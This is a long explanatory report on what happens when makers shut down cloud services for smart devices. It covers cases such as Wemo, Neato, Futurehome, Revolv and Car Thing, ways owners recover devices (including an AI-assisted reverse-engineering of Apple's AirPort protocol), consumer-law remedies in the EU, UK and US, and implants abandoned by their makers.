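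Adding each product's warranty to the month of its last sale in Belkin's table shows that only two products could still have been under warranty on 31 January: the outdoor plug, last sold in May 2023, and the small plug last sold that November. Both had three-year warranties. The other 19 products were out of warranty, and they lost their smart functions because they were not compatible with HomeKit. Belkin therefore offered money only to owners who might not have needed it, since both plugs were compatible with HomeKit. A few other owners may have qualified if shops sold old stock after Belkin's dates.

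The choice of date also excluded people whose warranties ran out during the notice period. If Belkin had counted warranties from the day of the announcement, some buyers of at least three more products would have qualified: two light switches last sold in September 2022 and a plug last sold that December.

Belkin advised other owners to take their devices to an electronic waste recycling centre. Harding cites an estimate by the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, that expired software and cancelled cloud services have created at least 130 million pounds of electronic waste since 2014. Many of the Wemo devices could presumably have lasted for years, since a plug or a light switch has few parts that wear out.

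Harding also recalls that Belkin closed the service for its Wemo cameras in 2020. Belkin announced that closure in April, planned it for May and then postponed it to the end of June. The 2025 notice was a clear improvement and the most useful thing Belkin did for Wemo owners.

### Testing the vendors' reasons

Several of the companies wrote that they needed their resources for something else. Bose said it could no longer sustain the cloud infrastructure behind an older generation of products. Belkin wanted to move resources to other parts of its business, and Google wanted to invest in newer thermostats. These explanations are believable, because a cloud service needs people as well as computers. Vorwerk took over a team of 14 to keep Neato's service running, according to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*. Stacey on IoT adds the cost of updates and of keeping a product compatible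 with services such as Alexa. It doubted that anyone would buy Insteon without a new source of income, and Insteon's new owners did introduce a subscription.

Cost explains why a company turns off its servers, but not why the device loses functions that don't need them. Bose's original plan would have ended the app and its revised plan kept it, yet Bose gave the same reason for closing the cloud in both. In their announcements, none of the six companies offered to continue the service for a fee, so it is impossible to know how many owners would have paid.

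Vorwerk gave security as its reason for closing Neato's cloud service early. When Neato shut down in 2023, Vorwerk promised to keep the service running for at least five years. Engadget's *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned* reported that Vorwerk would instead phase it out in the last quarter of 2025. The company said that security standards and regulations had advanced so far that it could no longer maintain the old system reliably, but it named no particular law or standard. It also said that it was not closing the service "out of convenience or incapacity". If Vorwerk was able to update the system, it must have decided that the work was not worth doing. Old cloud software does carry risks, but Vorwerk had owned Neato since 2017 and knew how old the system was when it made the promise.

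Google's version of this argument is stronger. Google said that the hardware in its early thermostats, the oldest of which dated from 2011, had become increasingly hard to update. It had also supported them for more than a decade without breaking a stated promise. But the thermostats can still send diagnostic logs to Google, which weakens its case a little.

Insolvency was a genuine reason for Insteon's shutdown, and it explains why nobody received a refund, but not why nobody received a warning. According to the company's statement, which TinkerTry reproduces, SmartLabs began looking for a buyer in November 2021 and expected to complete a sale in March 2022. The sale fell through, and on 22 March SmartLabs transferred its assets to a new company that would sell them to repay creditors. That company wrote to creditors on 12 April, and the servers stopped two days later. The managers may have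 feared that a public warning would drive away a buyer, but after 22 March they still had 23 days to tell customers or at least stop selling hubs.

A company may also close a service because few people still use it. Amazon hinted at this when it said that Halo faced "an increasingly crowded segment", and the age of the Kindles suggests it too. None of the six companies published user numbers, so outsiders can't check. Neato still had enough owners that one started a petition for open-source software with a goal of 5,000 signatures, according to heise online. Having few users also makes refunds or replacements cheaper, so low use is a reason to close a service but not to be stingy with the remaining owners.

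iFixit suspects another motive in the Kindle case, which is to make people buy new devices. It points out that Amazon had already removed the option to download purchased books from its website, and had updated newer Kindles so that owners could not copy books from them by cable. The discount fits this explanation, but it would also fit a company trying to placate its customers. The same motive cannot explain Halo, because Amazon left that market and had no new tracker to sell.

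### Questions for judging a closure

An outsider can judge a closure without knowing the company's motives by asking:

1. Had the warranty on the last unit sold expired before the service ended? For Wemo, the answer is no.
2. Did owners have at least six months between the first announcement and the closure? Google, Belkin and, after its extension, Bose all managed this.
3. Did the service last until any date the company had promised? Neato's did not.
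4. Did everyone whose warranty was running on the day of the announcement get a full refund, without having to buy anything else? Amazon's Halo refund meets this test for any device with a one-year warranty.
5. Does the device's main function still work without the company's servers, even after a factory reset or a change of router? SoundTouch speakers pass, and the old Kindles fail.
6. Did the company publish enough information for other people to write software that controls the device? Bose did.
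7. Could owners download their data, and did the company set a date for deleting its own copy? Halo and SoundTouch pass.

The answer to a question should count as no if the company has not published the information needed to answer it. Otherwise a vendor could improve its result by hiding the date of its last sale. Bose gets a yes on four questions (2, 5, 6 and 7) and Halo on two (4 and 7), but a recent buyer would have been better off with Halo, because a full refund is worth more than a local mode to someone who bought a device last month. Someone who has owned one for ten years would benefit more from the local mode.

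## Keeping a device working after its servers close

When a maker closes its servers, the owner of a device can sometimes restore the lost functions by replacing what the maker withdrew. The least invasive way is to use an interface the maker has published. The owner can also move the device to a local hub or replace the maker's app or server. The most invasive way is to replace the firmware, the software stored on the device.

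### Published interfaces and local hubs

Bose published an interface that lets SoundTouch owners use third-party software without changing anything on the speaker. Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* suggests that other makers could add a local interface before they disconnect a product. If a maker doesn't, the owner depends on the device already accepting local commands and on someone having worked out what they are.

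A local hub is a small computer in the house that takes over from the maker's hub or cloud. Devices that use Zigbee or Z-Wave are the easiest to move to one, because hubs from different companies support these standards. The owner may need to use the old hub to disconnect them before the move. When the smart-home company Wink began charging for its hub, Consumer Reports' *Wink tells users pay up or we will disable smart home hub* advised owners who were leaving to disconnect their devices from it first. A new hub does not help with a Wi-Fi device that accepts commands only from its maker's cloud.

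Insteon's users bought the company and charge a yearly fee only to customers who use the hub, according to CNX Software's *Is your smart home product being shutdown* (2022).

### Futurehome's new fee

The Norwegian company Futurehome sold a hub that controls lights, heating and car chargers. Rojas cites an account that it had promised customers no further fees after buying the hub. Futurehome went bankrupt, and on 20 May 2025 FHSD Connect bought the platform from the bankruptcy estate, according to Futurehome's *Terms of Use* (2025). On 26 June it introduced a yearly subscription, with a four-week free trial. The company says 38,000 households were affected, but elsewhere on its website it gives Futurehome's reach as "over 30,000".

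Futurehome's *FAQ Subscription* lists the fee as 1,380 kroner a year. Two years of fees come to more than the price of an early version of the hub, which Barnes, in *FutureHome*, reported as 2,499 kroner. FHSD's chief executive, Øyvind Fries, defended the fee as a way to pay for stable operation, development and support. Servers do cost money, and FHSD had not sold anyone a hub on the old terms. But according to Rojas, Futurehome's former owners hold half of FHSD, so some of the people behind the original company now collect the fee.

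Households that don't pay lose the app's controls and their automations. Lights still work from the wall, except with wireless switches that send their signals through the hub. A car charger starts as soon as someone plugs in the car, without waiting for cheap electricity. Smoke alarms still set each other off only if they have direct radio links. Futurehome tells owners to contact support if the links are missing, but it reserves phone and chat support for subscribers, so owners need to check their alarms before the trial ends.

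By 21 July 2025, three days before the first trials ended, the programmer Adrian Jagielak was working on a replacement for the app. *Futurehome Home Assistant add-on* (Jagielak, 2025) describes software that connects the hub to Home Assistant, the open-source smart-home program, and can control devices and pair new ones. It uses Futurehome's public local interface and other commands that Jagielak worked out independently.

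Futurehome can still close the local interface. Jagielak reports that the company first planned to disable it after a short grace period, then released firmware that leaves it open indefinitely. The FAQ warns that access may change, and the terms let the company alter the hub's firmware remotely without further notice. The terms prohibit reverse engineering except where the law allows it, although they state that the equipment belongs to the customer.

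Moving the devices to another company's hub avoids that risk. Futurehome's products use open standards, and Rojas reports that they work without Futurehome's hub or subscription once they are paired with Homey, a competing hub. The owner has to pay for the new hub, and Futurehome does not guarantee that every device will work with it.

### Replacement apps, servers and firmware

A replacement app has to send the device the same messages the maker's app did. Its developer therefore needs to know what those messages contain, which encryption may hide.

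A further problem is getting the device to connect to a replacement server. An owner can set up a home network so that requests for the maker's server go to a computer in the house. A well-designed device will connect only if that computer presents the maker's security certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, which only the maker has. A device that checks certificates carelessly may accept the substitute, but it may accept an attacker's server just as easily. Replacement is possible in some cases, and OpenMoxie, for example, replaces the closed servers of the Moxie robot.

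New firmware can give an owner the most control, but many attempts to install it are infeasible or needlessly invasive, according to *You Bought It, They Bricked It* (Humphries, 2026), a paper on recovering abandoned devices. A device may accept only firmware with the maker's digital signature, a code that the maker computes with a private key and the device checks before installing the firmware. If someone changes the firmware, the old signature no longer matches, and only the maker can produce a new one. Even on an unlocked device, the hardware may need drivers that only the manufacturer understands. Owners who succeed then depend on volunteers for updates.

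### Recovering Apple's AirPort protocol

Apple has retired its AirPort routers. Owners change the routers' settings with AirPort Utility, which Apple will not support on macOS 27 or iOS 27. Humphries used OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, running GPT-5.5 to build a replacement program.

Humphries first asked Codex to reconstruct the source code from Apple's compiled program. This was slow, because even the code for a button was mixed with graphics code unrelated to routers, and the results were hard to test. He then clicked through the program's functions while recording screenshots, descriptions of the visible controls, and the data passing between the computer and the router. Codex matched the recordings by time to work out which messages each click produced.

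Those messages were encrypted, so Codex used a debugger, a tool for inspecting software as it runs, to find the program's encryption routines and capture the temporary keys for each session. Once it could read the messages, Codex wrote a new program, used it to repeat the recorded tasks, and compared the new program's messages with those from Apple's program. When they differed, Codex revised the code and tried again. This took about 870 rounds and produced roughly 50,000 lines of code, including 650 tests.

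Matching the messages was not always enough. To set up a Time Capsule, a router with a built-in disk, Apple's program sent a group of settings in one batch. Codex treated sending the same settings in three batches as equivalent, but the router rejected them. Codex had to correct both its program and the test that had wrongly passed it.

The replacement also failed on an older AirPort Express, which used a substantially different version of the protocol. Humphries bought four more devices and made new recordings. The finished program worked with both protocol versions, on six models and four firmware versions. It could change the same settings as Apple's program, set up a router, reset it, erase its disk and install Apple's firmware. Humphries confirmed the main operations on physical devices.

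Humphries estimates that repeating the work with the finished method would take four to five days of human labour, compared with months by hand. Neither figure was measured, and the lower one excludes the trial and error of developing the method. The project also used billions of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, and Codex could draw on earlier work on part of the older protocol. Humphries still had to notice what the recordings had missed, check the tests and reset routers that Codex had left unusable. Some experiments made routers advertise poorly secured Wi-Fi networks. The project did not test PPPoE, a type of broadband connection, or most combinations of network settings.

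AirPorts were also unusually good candidates because they accept commands over the home network and Humphries had Apple's program and working routers to compare against throughout. Before a cloud service closes, owners of a device that depends on it would have to record what its servers send, which is another reason for vendors to give long notice.

### Missing knowledge and missing authority

Humphries distinguishes between missing knowledge and missing authority. Knowledge is missing when nobody outside the company knows which messages a device understands or when it will accept them. The AirPort project shows that AI can now recover some of this knowledge cheaply. Authority is missing when the device also requires a key, certificate or approval that the vendor controls. Even a perfect description of the messages does not solve this problem, because studying them does not reveal a properly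 protected private key.

The new program can manage an AirPort router without authorization from Apple, because the router accepts commands from anyone with its password. The program can also install firmware that Apple has signed, but it cannot sign a new version that fixes a security hole.

Humphries therefore proposes control transfer. When support ends, the vendor should leave the owner a way to operate the device locally, release the information and permissions that replacement software needs, or let the owner authorise a new controller. The vendor would not have to run servers forever or reveal keys shared by many devices. The proposal applies only where the main functions run locally or someone else could reasonably replace the vendor's part. To prevent strangers from taking control, each device could have its own owner key or require someone to be physically present to authorise a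 new controller. A vendor that offers no way to transfer control would have to say so prominently before the sale.

According to Humphries, cheap recovery means that disabling hardware that could run locally is increasingly a business choice. The AirPort project supports this as far as documentation costs are concerned, since a vendor already has the information that Codex had to reconstruct. But the project does not measure the cost of testing a final update, replacing shared keys or checking other companies' licences. A bankrupt vendor may be unable to pay for any of this, so building the transfer mechanism into the product before the first sale would be safer.

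If AI makes recovery cheap enough, a legal duty to transfer control would be unnecessary only for devices whose owners already have the authority to operate them. Owners of other devices would still need the vendor to hand over that authority, because outsiders cannot recreate it.

### What American copyright law allows

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is usually copyrighted, so an owner who bypasses its lock may violate the law even without copying anything.

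The statute has a permanent exception for interoperability, the ability of programs to work together. Someone who lawfully obtained a program may bypass its lock to learn what an independently written program needs to work with it, if that information is not already readily available. They may also share the information and the tools for this purpose, as long as doing so does not infringe copyright or break another law. The AirPort project seems to fit this exception, since it aimed to create a new program that could communicate with Apple's routers.

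The Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions every three years. Those that took effect in October 2024 let owners bypass locks to diagnose, maintain or repair most consumer devices, and to run compatible software on routers, smart televisions and voice assistants. Repair means restoring a device to its original specifications or to later ones its maker authorised. Restoring remote control of a thermostat after a shutdown arguably qualifies as repair, but adding a function the thermostat never had probably does not.

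These temporary exemptions cover bypassing a lock, but Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose, and the Librarian cannot waive this ban. An owner may therefore be free to unlock a thermostat but not to give a neighbour the program they used, unless the interoperability exception applies. It is safer to share a description of the protocol, or a replacement app that contains no unlocking code and none of the maker's own code.

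### The security of old devices and apps

A new app for an old device does not fix the security holes in the device's firmware. These holes matter most in routers, which connect directly to the internet, so a revived AirPort is riskier than a revived lamp.

In *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (2021), Wang, Jiang and colleagues listed 894 unsupported models from D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear. They searched for them each week between June 2020 and May 2021 using ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The final search found 2,166,088 devices online, almost all routers and cameras. At least 293,478 had been without support for more than five years. The total did not fall steadily, perhaps because people could still buy the products. Amazon sold 40 of the unsupported D-Link models.

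The count may be too high, because in a preliminary test of ten models, the researchers could confirm only 24% to 70% of the ZoomEye results they sampled for each one. Even so, unsupported devices are a real danger. D-Link ended support for its DSL-2640B router in 2013 and declined to fix five vulnerabilities discovered in 2020. Nearly 126,000 of these routers were still online, and attackers had already used malware to redirect their owners' web traffic. Across D-Link's unsupported models, Wang and colleagues found 294 known vulnerabilities, 182 of which became known after support ended.

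Phone apps carry different risks. For their September 2026 study, Kang and colleagues used a text classifier to search a research archive of more than four million Android apps. It picked out 95,058 that appeared to control connected devices, and 61,500 of these counted as abandoned. The researchers used software to check each app's code for outdated libraries and unsafe internet addresses, and to trace where the app might send data. They then ran the same tests on 500 of the most-installed device apps that were still receiving updates.

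| What the tests found | Abandoned apps | Maintained apps |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with a library matched to a known vulnerability | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| Apps with at least one unreachable address | 100% | 88.8% |
| Apps with at least one address on a blocklist | 69.4% | 11.4% |
| Apps using outdated encryption | 8.4% | 17% |
| Data destinations that were unreachable, on a blocklist or under new ownership | 40.8% | 0.4% |

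The study's main figure, 73.6%, is weak evidence that abandonment makes apps dangerous, because maintained apps scored almost as high and many of the matches were wrong. The researchers checked 100 apps by hand and found that the software had misidentified 17.7% of library versions. Even where the version was right, 52.5% of the vulnerability matches were false. The blocklist figure is also less serious than it sounds, because most matches involved advertising, and only 5% of the abandoned apps contained an address listed as malicious.

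The difference in data destinations is more worrying, because an abandoned app cannot receive an update with a new address. But the 40.8% is a share of destinations, not apps. The software found 1,444 apps, or 2.3% of the total, that could send data to a risky address. Manual checks suggest about a fifth of the data paths it reported were wrong. The maintained apps were also unusually popular and well funded, which may explain part of the gap.

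An owner can reduce both kinds of risk by deleting the old app, controlling the device locally and blocking its internet access at the router. Consumer Reports also wants makers to issue a final security update, close unused connections and tell owners how to take the device offline. An unsupported router has to stay online to work, so its owner should replace it unless someone can supply secure new firmware.

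## Getting a refund or another legal remedy

Nest offered owners of its Revolv smart-home hub their $299 back when it closed the service, and Spotify refunded many buyers of its Car Thing music player. Neither company made the offer in its first announcement, and no court ordered either to pay. Any owner can ask the maker for a refund. If the maker refuses, the owner can turn to the shop that sold the device, the card issuer, a consumer authority or a court. If the maker is insolvent, the owner can claim a share of any money left.

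### The manufacturer's warranty and the shop

Under a warranty, a manufacturer usually promises to repair or replace a defective product for a limited time. According to the FTC (2016), Revolv's warranty covered "defects in materials or workmanship" for one year, and it had expired for every hub when Nest announced the shutdown. Even if a warranty is still valid, the manufacturer can argue that a closed server is not a defect in the device.

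Consumers in Europe also have a claim against the shop, whatever the manufacturer's warranty covers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets the rules for devices sold since 1 January 2022. It covers "goods with digital elements", which are physical products that cannot perform their functions without some digital content or service. It also covers the server that a smart lamp relies on if the sales contract includes it, even when another company runs the server.

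The product must "conform", which means that it must match what the buyer and seller agreed and have the durability, security and functions that people can reasonably expect from a product of its type, given the manufacturer's advertising. If it does not conform, the buyer can choose a free repair or a replacement. If the seller provides neither, the buyer can demand part of the price back or return the product for a full refund. The buyer cannot return it for a minor defect, but the seller has to prove that the defect is minor.

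The time limit depends on whether the contract provides a continuous digital service or supplies all the software at the start. For a continuous service, such as live traffic data for a navigation device, the seller is liable for any failure in the first two years, or for longer if the contract promises a longer service, and has to prove that the service conformed. For a product that comes with all its software, such as a digital photo frame, the seller is liable for defects that existed at delivery and appear within two years. The law presumes that a defect that appears in the first year existed at delivery. EU countries can set longer limits.

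For products of the second kind, the seller must also make sure the buyer receives the updates needed to keep the product in conformity, for as long as the buyer "may reasonably expect". Lawyers disagree about how long that is. Kalamees, in *Goods with Digital Elements And The Seller's Updating Obligation*, cites one view that the period cannot exceed two years and another that it could be ten years for a heating device. Kalamees thinks the buyer of a €15 photo frame should probably expect no updates, and leaves open what the buyer of a €200 fitness tracker should expect. The longer reading fits the directive's text better, since the directive sets a two-year minimum for continuous services but no specific period for these products.

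But that reading may not help the owner of a cloud-dependent device, because the duty is to supply updates, and keeping a server running is not obviously an update. The owner could more plausibly argue that the server is a continuous service, but the seller's liability for that ends after two years unless the contract promised more.

A seller can avoid the update duty by telling the buyer specifically that the product will not receive updates and getting the buyer's separate agreement. Dutch government guidance, *Rules for smart devices and digital products*, gives businesses the same advice. A clause in the general terms that lets the company discontinue its service at any time would not meet these conditions. Terms that take away the buyer's rights under the directive are also not binding.

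The shop is liable if the updates stop, even though it may have no control over them. Kalamees gives the example of a local electronics shop that has no direct contact with the manufacturer. The directive entitles the shop to claim in turn from the company responsible, but leaves the details to national law. Kalamees concludes that the directive sets out this right in less detail than the shop's duties to the consumer. This liability is hard on small shops, but it gives the consumer a nearby business to claim from, even if the manufacturer is abroad or bankrupt.

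British buyers do not have the EU's update rules. Orrick's *New EU Consumer Law Protections* (2022) explains that UK consumer law mainly reflects the EU law in force before the end of 2020. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods must be of satisfactory quality, which includes durability. A buyer in England has six years to sue. After the first six months, the buyer usually has to prove that the fault existed at delivery, which is difficult if the product worked until its server shut down.

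Most American states have a similar rule, the implied warranty of merchantability, which requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose. Buyers generally have four years from delivery to sue, although sellers can often shorten or exclude the warranty. The warranty also concerns the product's condition when it was sold, so American owners have the same problem as British ones.

### The card issuer

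A card issuer can reverse a payment (a chargeback) if the buyer shows that the product never arrived or was not as described. The US Fair Credit Billing Act gives a credit card holder 60 days from the first statement containing the error to dispute a charge. Visa and Mastercard allow longer for some disputes, but generally no more than 540 days after the payment. A chargeback may therefore help someone who bought a device just before its maker announced a shutdown, or who paid in advance for a subscription.

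British credit card holders have a stronger right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which makes the card issuer share the seller's liability for an item that costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The buyer still needs a valid claim against the seller, but can collect from the card issuer if the seller has gone bankrupt.

### Revolv and the consumer authority

A consumer authority such as the FTC chooses which companies to investigate and does not normally pursue one person's refund. To act against a practice as unfair, the FTC has to show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and that its benefits do not outweigh the injury. Revolv is the best-known case in which the agency considered whether disabling a device was unfair.

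Revolv began selling its hub in about September 2013. The hub let people control lights, locks, thermostats and sound systems from different brands through one app, and it needed Revolv's cloud service to work. The law professor Aaron Perzanowski writes in *FTC's Revolv investigation* that the hub came with a "lifetime subscription". Nest bought the company in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub, but kept the service running. In late February 2016, Nest announced that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May. It later postponed the shutdown to 19 June, so the last buyers had about 20 months of use.

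Nest first told angry owners that it would deal with complaints case by case, but within a couple of weeks it was offering full refunds. Perzanowski guesses that the FTC's investigation had a lot to do with this, and says the agency's lawyers already knew about the shutdown on the morning the story broke. The timing fits this explanation, although Nest was also getting bad press.

The FTC closed the investigation on 7 July 2016 with a letter to Nest. The staff had been concerned that reasonable consumers would not expect the hubs to become unusable, and that disabling them would cause substantial harm that owners could not avoid. In the letter, the FTC compared the case with that of Orkin, a pest control company that sold "lifetime" guarantees for a fixed yearly fee and then raised the fee. The FTC had ruled that Orkin's increase was unfair.

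The staff decided not to recommend action against Nest, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and partly because Nest was refunding owners and had told them so by email, in the app and on its website. The staff added in the letter that closing the case did not mean Nest had obeyed the law.

Owners of other devices can quote the letter, but it is not a precedent. Because Nest gave refunds, the FTC could close the case without deciding whether a company may disable a product customers have paid for. The letter is also less useful to owners of a degraded device, such as an early Nest thermostat that still controls the heating. Perzanowski asked at the time which injuries the agency would take seriously, short of a device becoming inoperable.

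It is also unclear why the number of hubs sold should matter to someone who owns one. Consumer Reports' *How to Kill a Smart Device*, written after Spotify announced the end of Car Thing, asks whether buyers lose their rights if a company has sold only a few thousand devices. It calls on the FTC to set a clear standard for connected products instead of acting only in occasional cases.

### Car Thing and the group lawsuit

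Car Thing was a small screen with a large dial that fitted onto a car's air vent and controlled Spotify through the driver's phone. Spotify sold it to a limited group in 2021, then to the American public for $89.99 from February 2022. Owners also had to pay for a Spotify Premium account.

Spotify stopped making Car Thing in July 2022. Gizmodo (2022) reported that the decision cost the company about €31 million, and quoted a spokesperson as saying existing devices would "perform as intended". On 23 May 2024, Spotify announced that every Car Thing would stop working on 9 December. Radio Ink's *Spotify To Brick ‘Car Thing,’ Its Radio Dashboard Competitor* quotes the company's advice to reset the device and dispose of it as electronic waste.

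Consumer Reports calculated that buyers would get 17 to 22 months of use, but it seems to have counted to December 2023. The dates in its article give 29 to 34 months.

Three owners filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, on 28 May 2024. The complaint, *Mazumder v. Spotify USA Inc* (2024), alleges that Spotify hid its ability to disable the device and that the owners would have paid less or not bought it had they known. One owner had paid $84.79 and another $87.09. Four of the seven claims relied on state laws against deceptive or unfair business practices, and one on unjust enrichment. The other two, under a federal computer-crime law and an old rule against interfering with another person's property, treated the disabling itself as the wrong. None of the claims was for breach of warranty.

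Spotify at first refused refunds. On 30 May, Engadget's *Spotify says it will refund Car Thing purchases* reported that customers with proof of purchase could get their money back. Spotify said that refunds had begun on 24 May, four days before the owners sued, so the lawsuit may not have been the cause. Tom's Guide's *Spotify is refunding Car Thing owners* suggests that the company may have wanted to preempt legal action.

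The owners had dropped the lawsuit by July 2024 but kept the right to refile it. Complete Music Update's *One Liners* (2024) reported that refunds were only for people who had bought directly from Spotify.

If the lawsuit had continued, Spotify might have stopped it with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In *Capolongo v. Spotify USA Inc*, federal judge John Koeltl (2026) considered such a clause in a proposed class action that accused Spotify of "payola", or taking payment to promote music. The customer argued that arbitration would not give her enough access to evidence. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*, the judge sent the dispute to arbitration anyway, and the class claims failed because Spotify's terms allow customers to bring claims only as individuals. Spotify could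 probably have used any similar clause in its terms against Car Thing owners, since they all needed a Spotify account, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $90 on their own.

Group lawsuits can also fail because the advertising was often true when the owner bought the device. Meta's Portal, a video-calling device launched in 2018, lost many of its functions after Meta discontinued it in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sheds Bulk of Consumer Suit Over Portal Device ‘Bricking’* (2025) reported that Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the buyers' claims because Meta's statements had not been false at the time of purchase. Two months earlier, the judge had said that removing the functions "seems wrong", according to Eslinger's *Meta Beats False Ad Suit Over Bricked Devices, For Now* (2025).

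The buyers had more success with a revised complaint in July 2026. Mealey's *Judge Won’t Dismiss Claims Against Meta For Making ‘Portal’ Products Obsolete* (2026) reported that two claims could continue, one that Meta had acted unfairly under California's Unfair Competition Law and one that it had broken the duty of good faith that comes with every contract. Loeb & Loeb's *Decision Over Discontinuation of Device Features* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that Meta had harmed buyers by removing core functions before the end of the product's useful life, even though the warranties had expired. The court also suggested that calling a feature "built-in" could lead reasonable buyers to think it was permanent, and that a general warning that functions may change might not correct that impression.

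The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Meta had broken the law. The argument is still promising for owners because it does not require a false statement or a valid warranty. According to *SB 898 (Weber Pierson)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on minimum support periods, anyone who has lost money or property through unfair competition can sue under the California law. A court can order the company to stop the practice or return money, but it cannot award damages.

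### Claiming from an insolvent maker

If a device's maker is insolvent, the owner has to send a claim and proof of purchase to the person handling the company's affairs before a fixed deadline. The owner must show that the company owes them money, which may be hard if the device worked when it arrived and the company never promised how long it would last.

Even a valid claim may pay very little. Secured creditors, such as a bank that lent money against the company's assets, are paid first from the sale of those assets. The costs of the proceedings and certain other debts, such as some unpaid wages, come next. Device owners usually share whatever is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. If those creditors receive five cents on the dollar, someone owed $299 for a hub gets about $15.

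Under American bankruptcy law, a consumer who paid in advance for a service that the company never provided has priority over ordinary unsecured creditors for up to $3,800. Someone who paid for a year's subscription just before the servers closed may therefore recover more than someone who bought the device.

A company that buys an insolvent maker's product line usually does not take on the maker's old promises, which is one reason Futurehome's customers had little protection against the new owner's yearly fee. Consumer Reports suggests that makers put enough money in escrow with a third party to fund at least a year of servers and engineering. It considers this more useful to the average customer than access to the source code.

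### A $120 camera disabled after three years

Suppose someone buys a connected camera for $120 with a one-year warranty and no stated support period. Three years later, the maker is still in business but disables the camera.

In an EU country that applies the two-year minimum, the buyer probably has no claim against the shop, because its liability for the service ended a year earlier. A buyer in the Netherlands, which has no fixed time limit, can argue that a camera should last longer than three years.

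If the box promised five years of service, however, the shop would probably be liable for all five years in every EU country. The shop could not repair the camera without the maker's server, and a replacement of the same model would not work either, so the buyer could return the original and ask for the $120 back. A buyer who preferred to keep the camera could ask for a price reduction. The directive bases the reduction on the loss in value and gives no further formula, but losing two of the five years suggests $48.

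A British buyer is still within the six-year limit and can argue that the camera was not durable enough. The court may reduce any refund to reflect three years of use. Section 75 would probably not help, because at $1.30 to the pound the camera cost about £92, just below the threshold.

For a buyer in the United States, the warranty ended two years ago and it is too late for a chargeback. The buyer may have a year left to sue under the implied warranty, but would have to explain how a camera that worked for three years was unfit when sold. A group lawsuit like the one over Portal is more promising, unless the buyer accepted an arbitration clause. Many of these clauses allow claims in small-claims court, which is cheap enough for a $120 dispute, but the buyer would need a legal ground for the refund. The buyer can also ask the maker for a refund and complain to the FTC and the state's attorney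 general at no cost.

### A paid AI subscription whose model is withdrawn

Suppose someone pays $240 for a year's access to an AI chatbot, mainly to use one model. After seven months, the provider withdraws that model and offers a newer one.

For a consumer in the EU, *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) probably applies. It covers digital services that a consumer pays for, and a chatbot fits its definition, which includes services for creating and processing data. The service must conform to the contract for the whole subscription, and the provider has to prove that it did.

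A provider can change the service beyond what is necessary to keep it in conformity only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. The provider must explain the change clearly and cannot charge extra for it. If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the provider must also give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can cancel within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. In the example, the consumer would get back $100 for the remaining five months, while someone who pays $20 a month would get back less than $20. The provider has to pay within 14 days.

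The parties would mainly dispute whether losing the model is a minor change. The provider could point out that the new model scores higher on tests and that the contract promised a chatbot, not a particular model. The consumer's case is stronger if the provider advertised the old model by name, or if the new one cannot do a task the consumer needed the old one for. The provider can avoid cancellations by keeping the old model available at no extra cost.

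A consumer who subscribed less than two weeks ago may have a simpler remedy. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Decides When Streaming Subscriptions Are Subject to the Right of Withdrawal* describes a July 2026 ruling by the EU's highest court on a television streaming service. The court held that a service that does more than supply fixed content, for example by adapting to its users, is a digital service. Consumers can cancel such a service within 14 days, although they may have to pay for what they have used. The case did not concern AI, but the same reasoning may apply to chatbots, since they adapt to their users at least as much as a list of recommended films does.

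The directive protects only consumers, so a company that uses a hosted model in its business has none of these rights and must rely on its contract. American consumers are in a similar position, since no general federal law gives them 30 days to cancel with a refund when a service gets worse. Before paying for a year in advance, they should check whether the terms let the provider withdraw a model, whether prepaid fees are refundable, and whether disputes must go to arbitration.

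Even in the EU, the directive does not require compensation for the time a customer spent adapting their work to the old model, which it leaves to national law. A consumer who cancels can still ask for the content they created with the service, free of charge and in a common machine-readable format.

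## Protecting patients when a medical device loses its maker

Someone with an electronic implant may be unable to discard it and buy another, as the owner of a dead camera can, because removing it takes surgery and there may be no replacement from another company. *Abandoned* (Drew, 2022), a feature in the journal Nature, describes four makers of nerve-stimulating implants, used by thousands of people, that went bankrupt, closed or dropped a product between 2019 and 2022.

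### What an implant needs after surgery

An implant is often only one part of a larger system. *An update on visual prosthesis* (Ramirez, Drew-Bear and colleagues, 2023) describes the most common type of retinal implant, in which a camera, a signal processor and a transmitter stay outside the body. The receiver, stimulator and electrodes are inside, and they do nothing until the outside parts send them power and data. Other implants have a hand-held remote control, or a battery under the skin and software that a doctor uses to adjust the strength and pattern of the pulses.

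| What the patient needs | What happens when the maker stops supplying it |
|---|---|
| External processor or remote control | It works until it breaks, and then the implant has no power or instructions |
| Batteries, cables and other spare parts | Patients use up existing stock, then look for substitutes |
| Programming software | The implant keeps its last settings, and doctors cannot adjust them |
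| Trained staff | Nobody can answer a surgeon's or radiologist's questions about the device |
| An app or server, for some products | Functions that need it stop on the day it closes |

A patient whose implant needs no server may be able to use it normally for years after the maker closes, but one worn cable or flat battery can end the treatment.

### The Argus II retinal implant

Retinitis pigmentosa is a group of inherited diseases that destroy the retina's light-sensitive cells but leave many of the nerve cells behind them intact. The Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, stimulated those surviving cells. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a camera on a pair of glasses captured the scene and a separate external unit converted the picture into signals, which were sent by radio to a coil in the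 implant. Sixty electrodes on the surface of the retina then delivered small electrical pulses.

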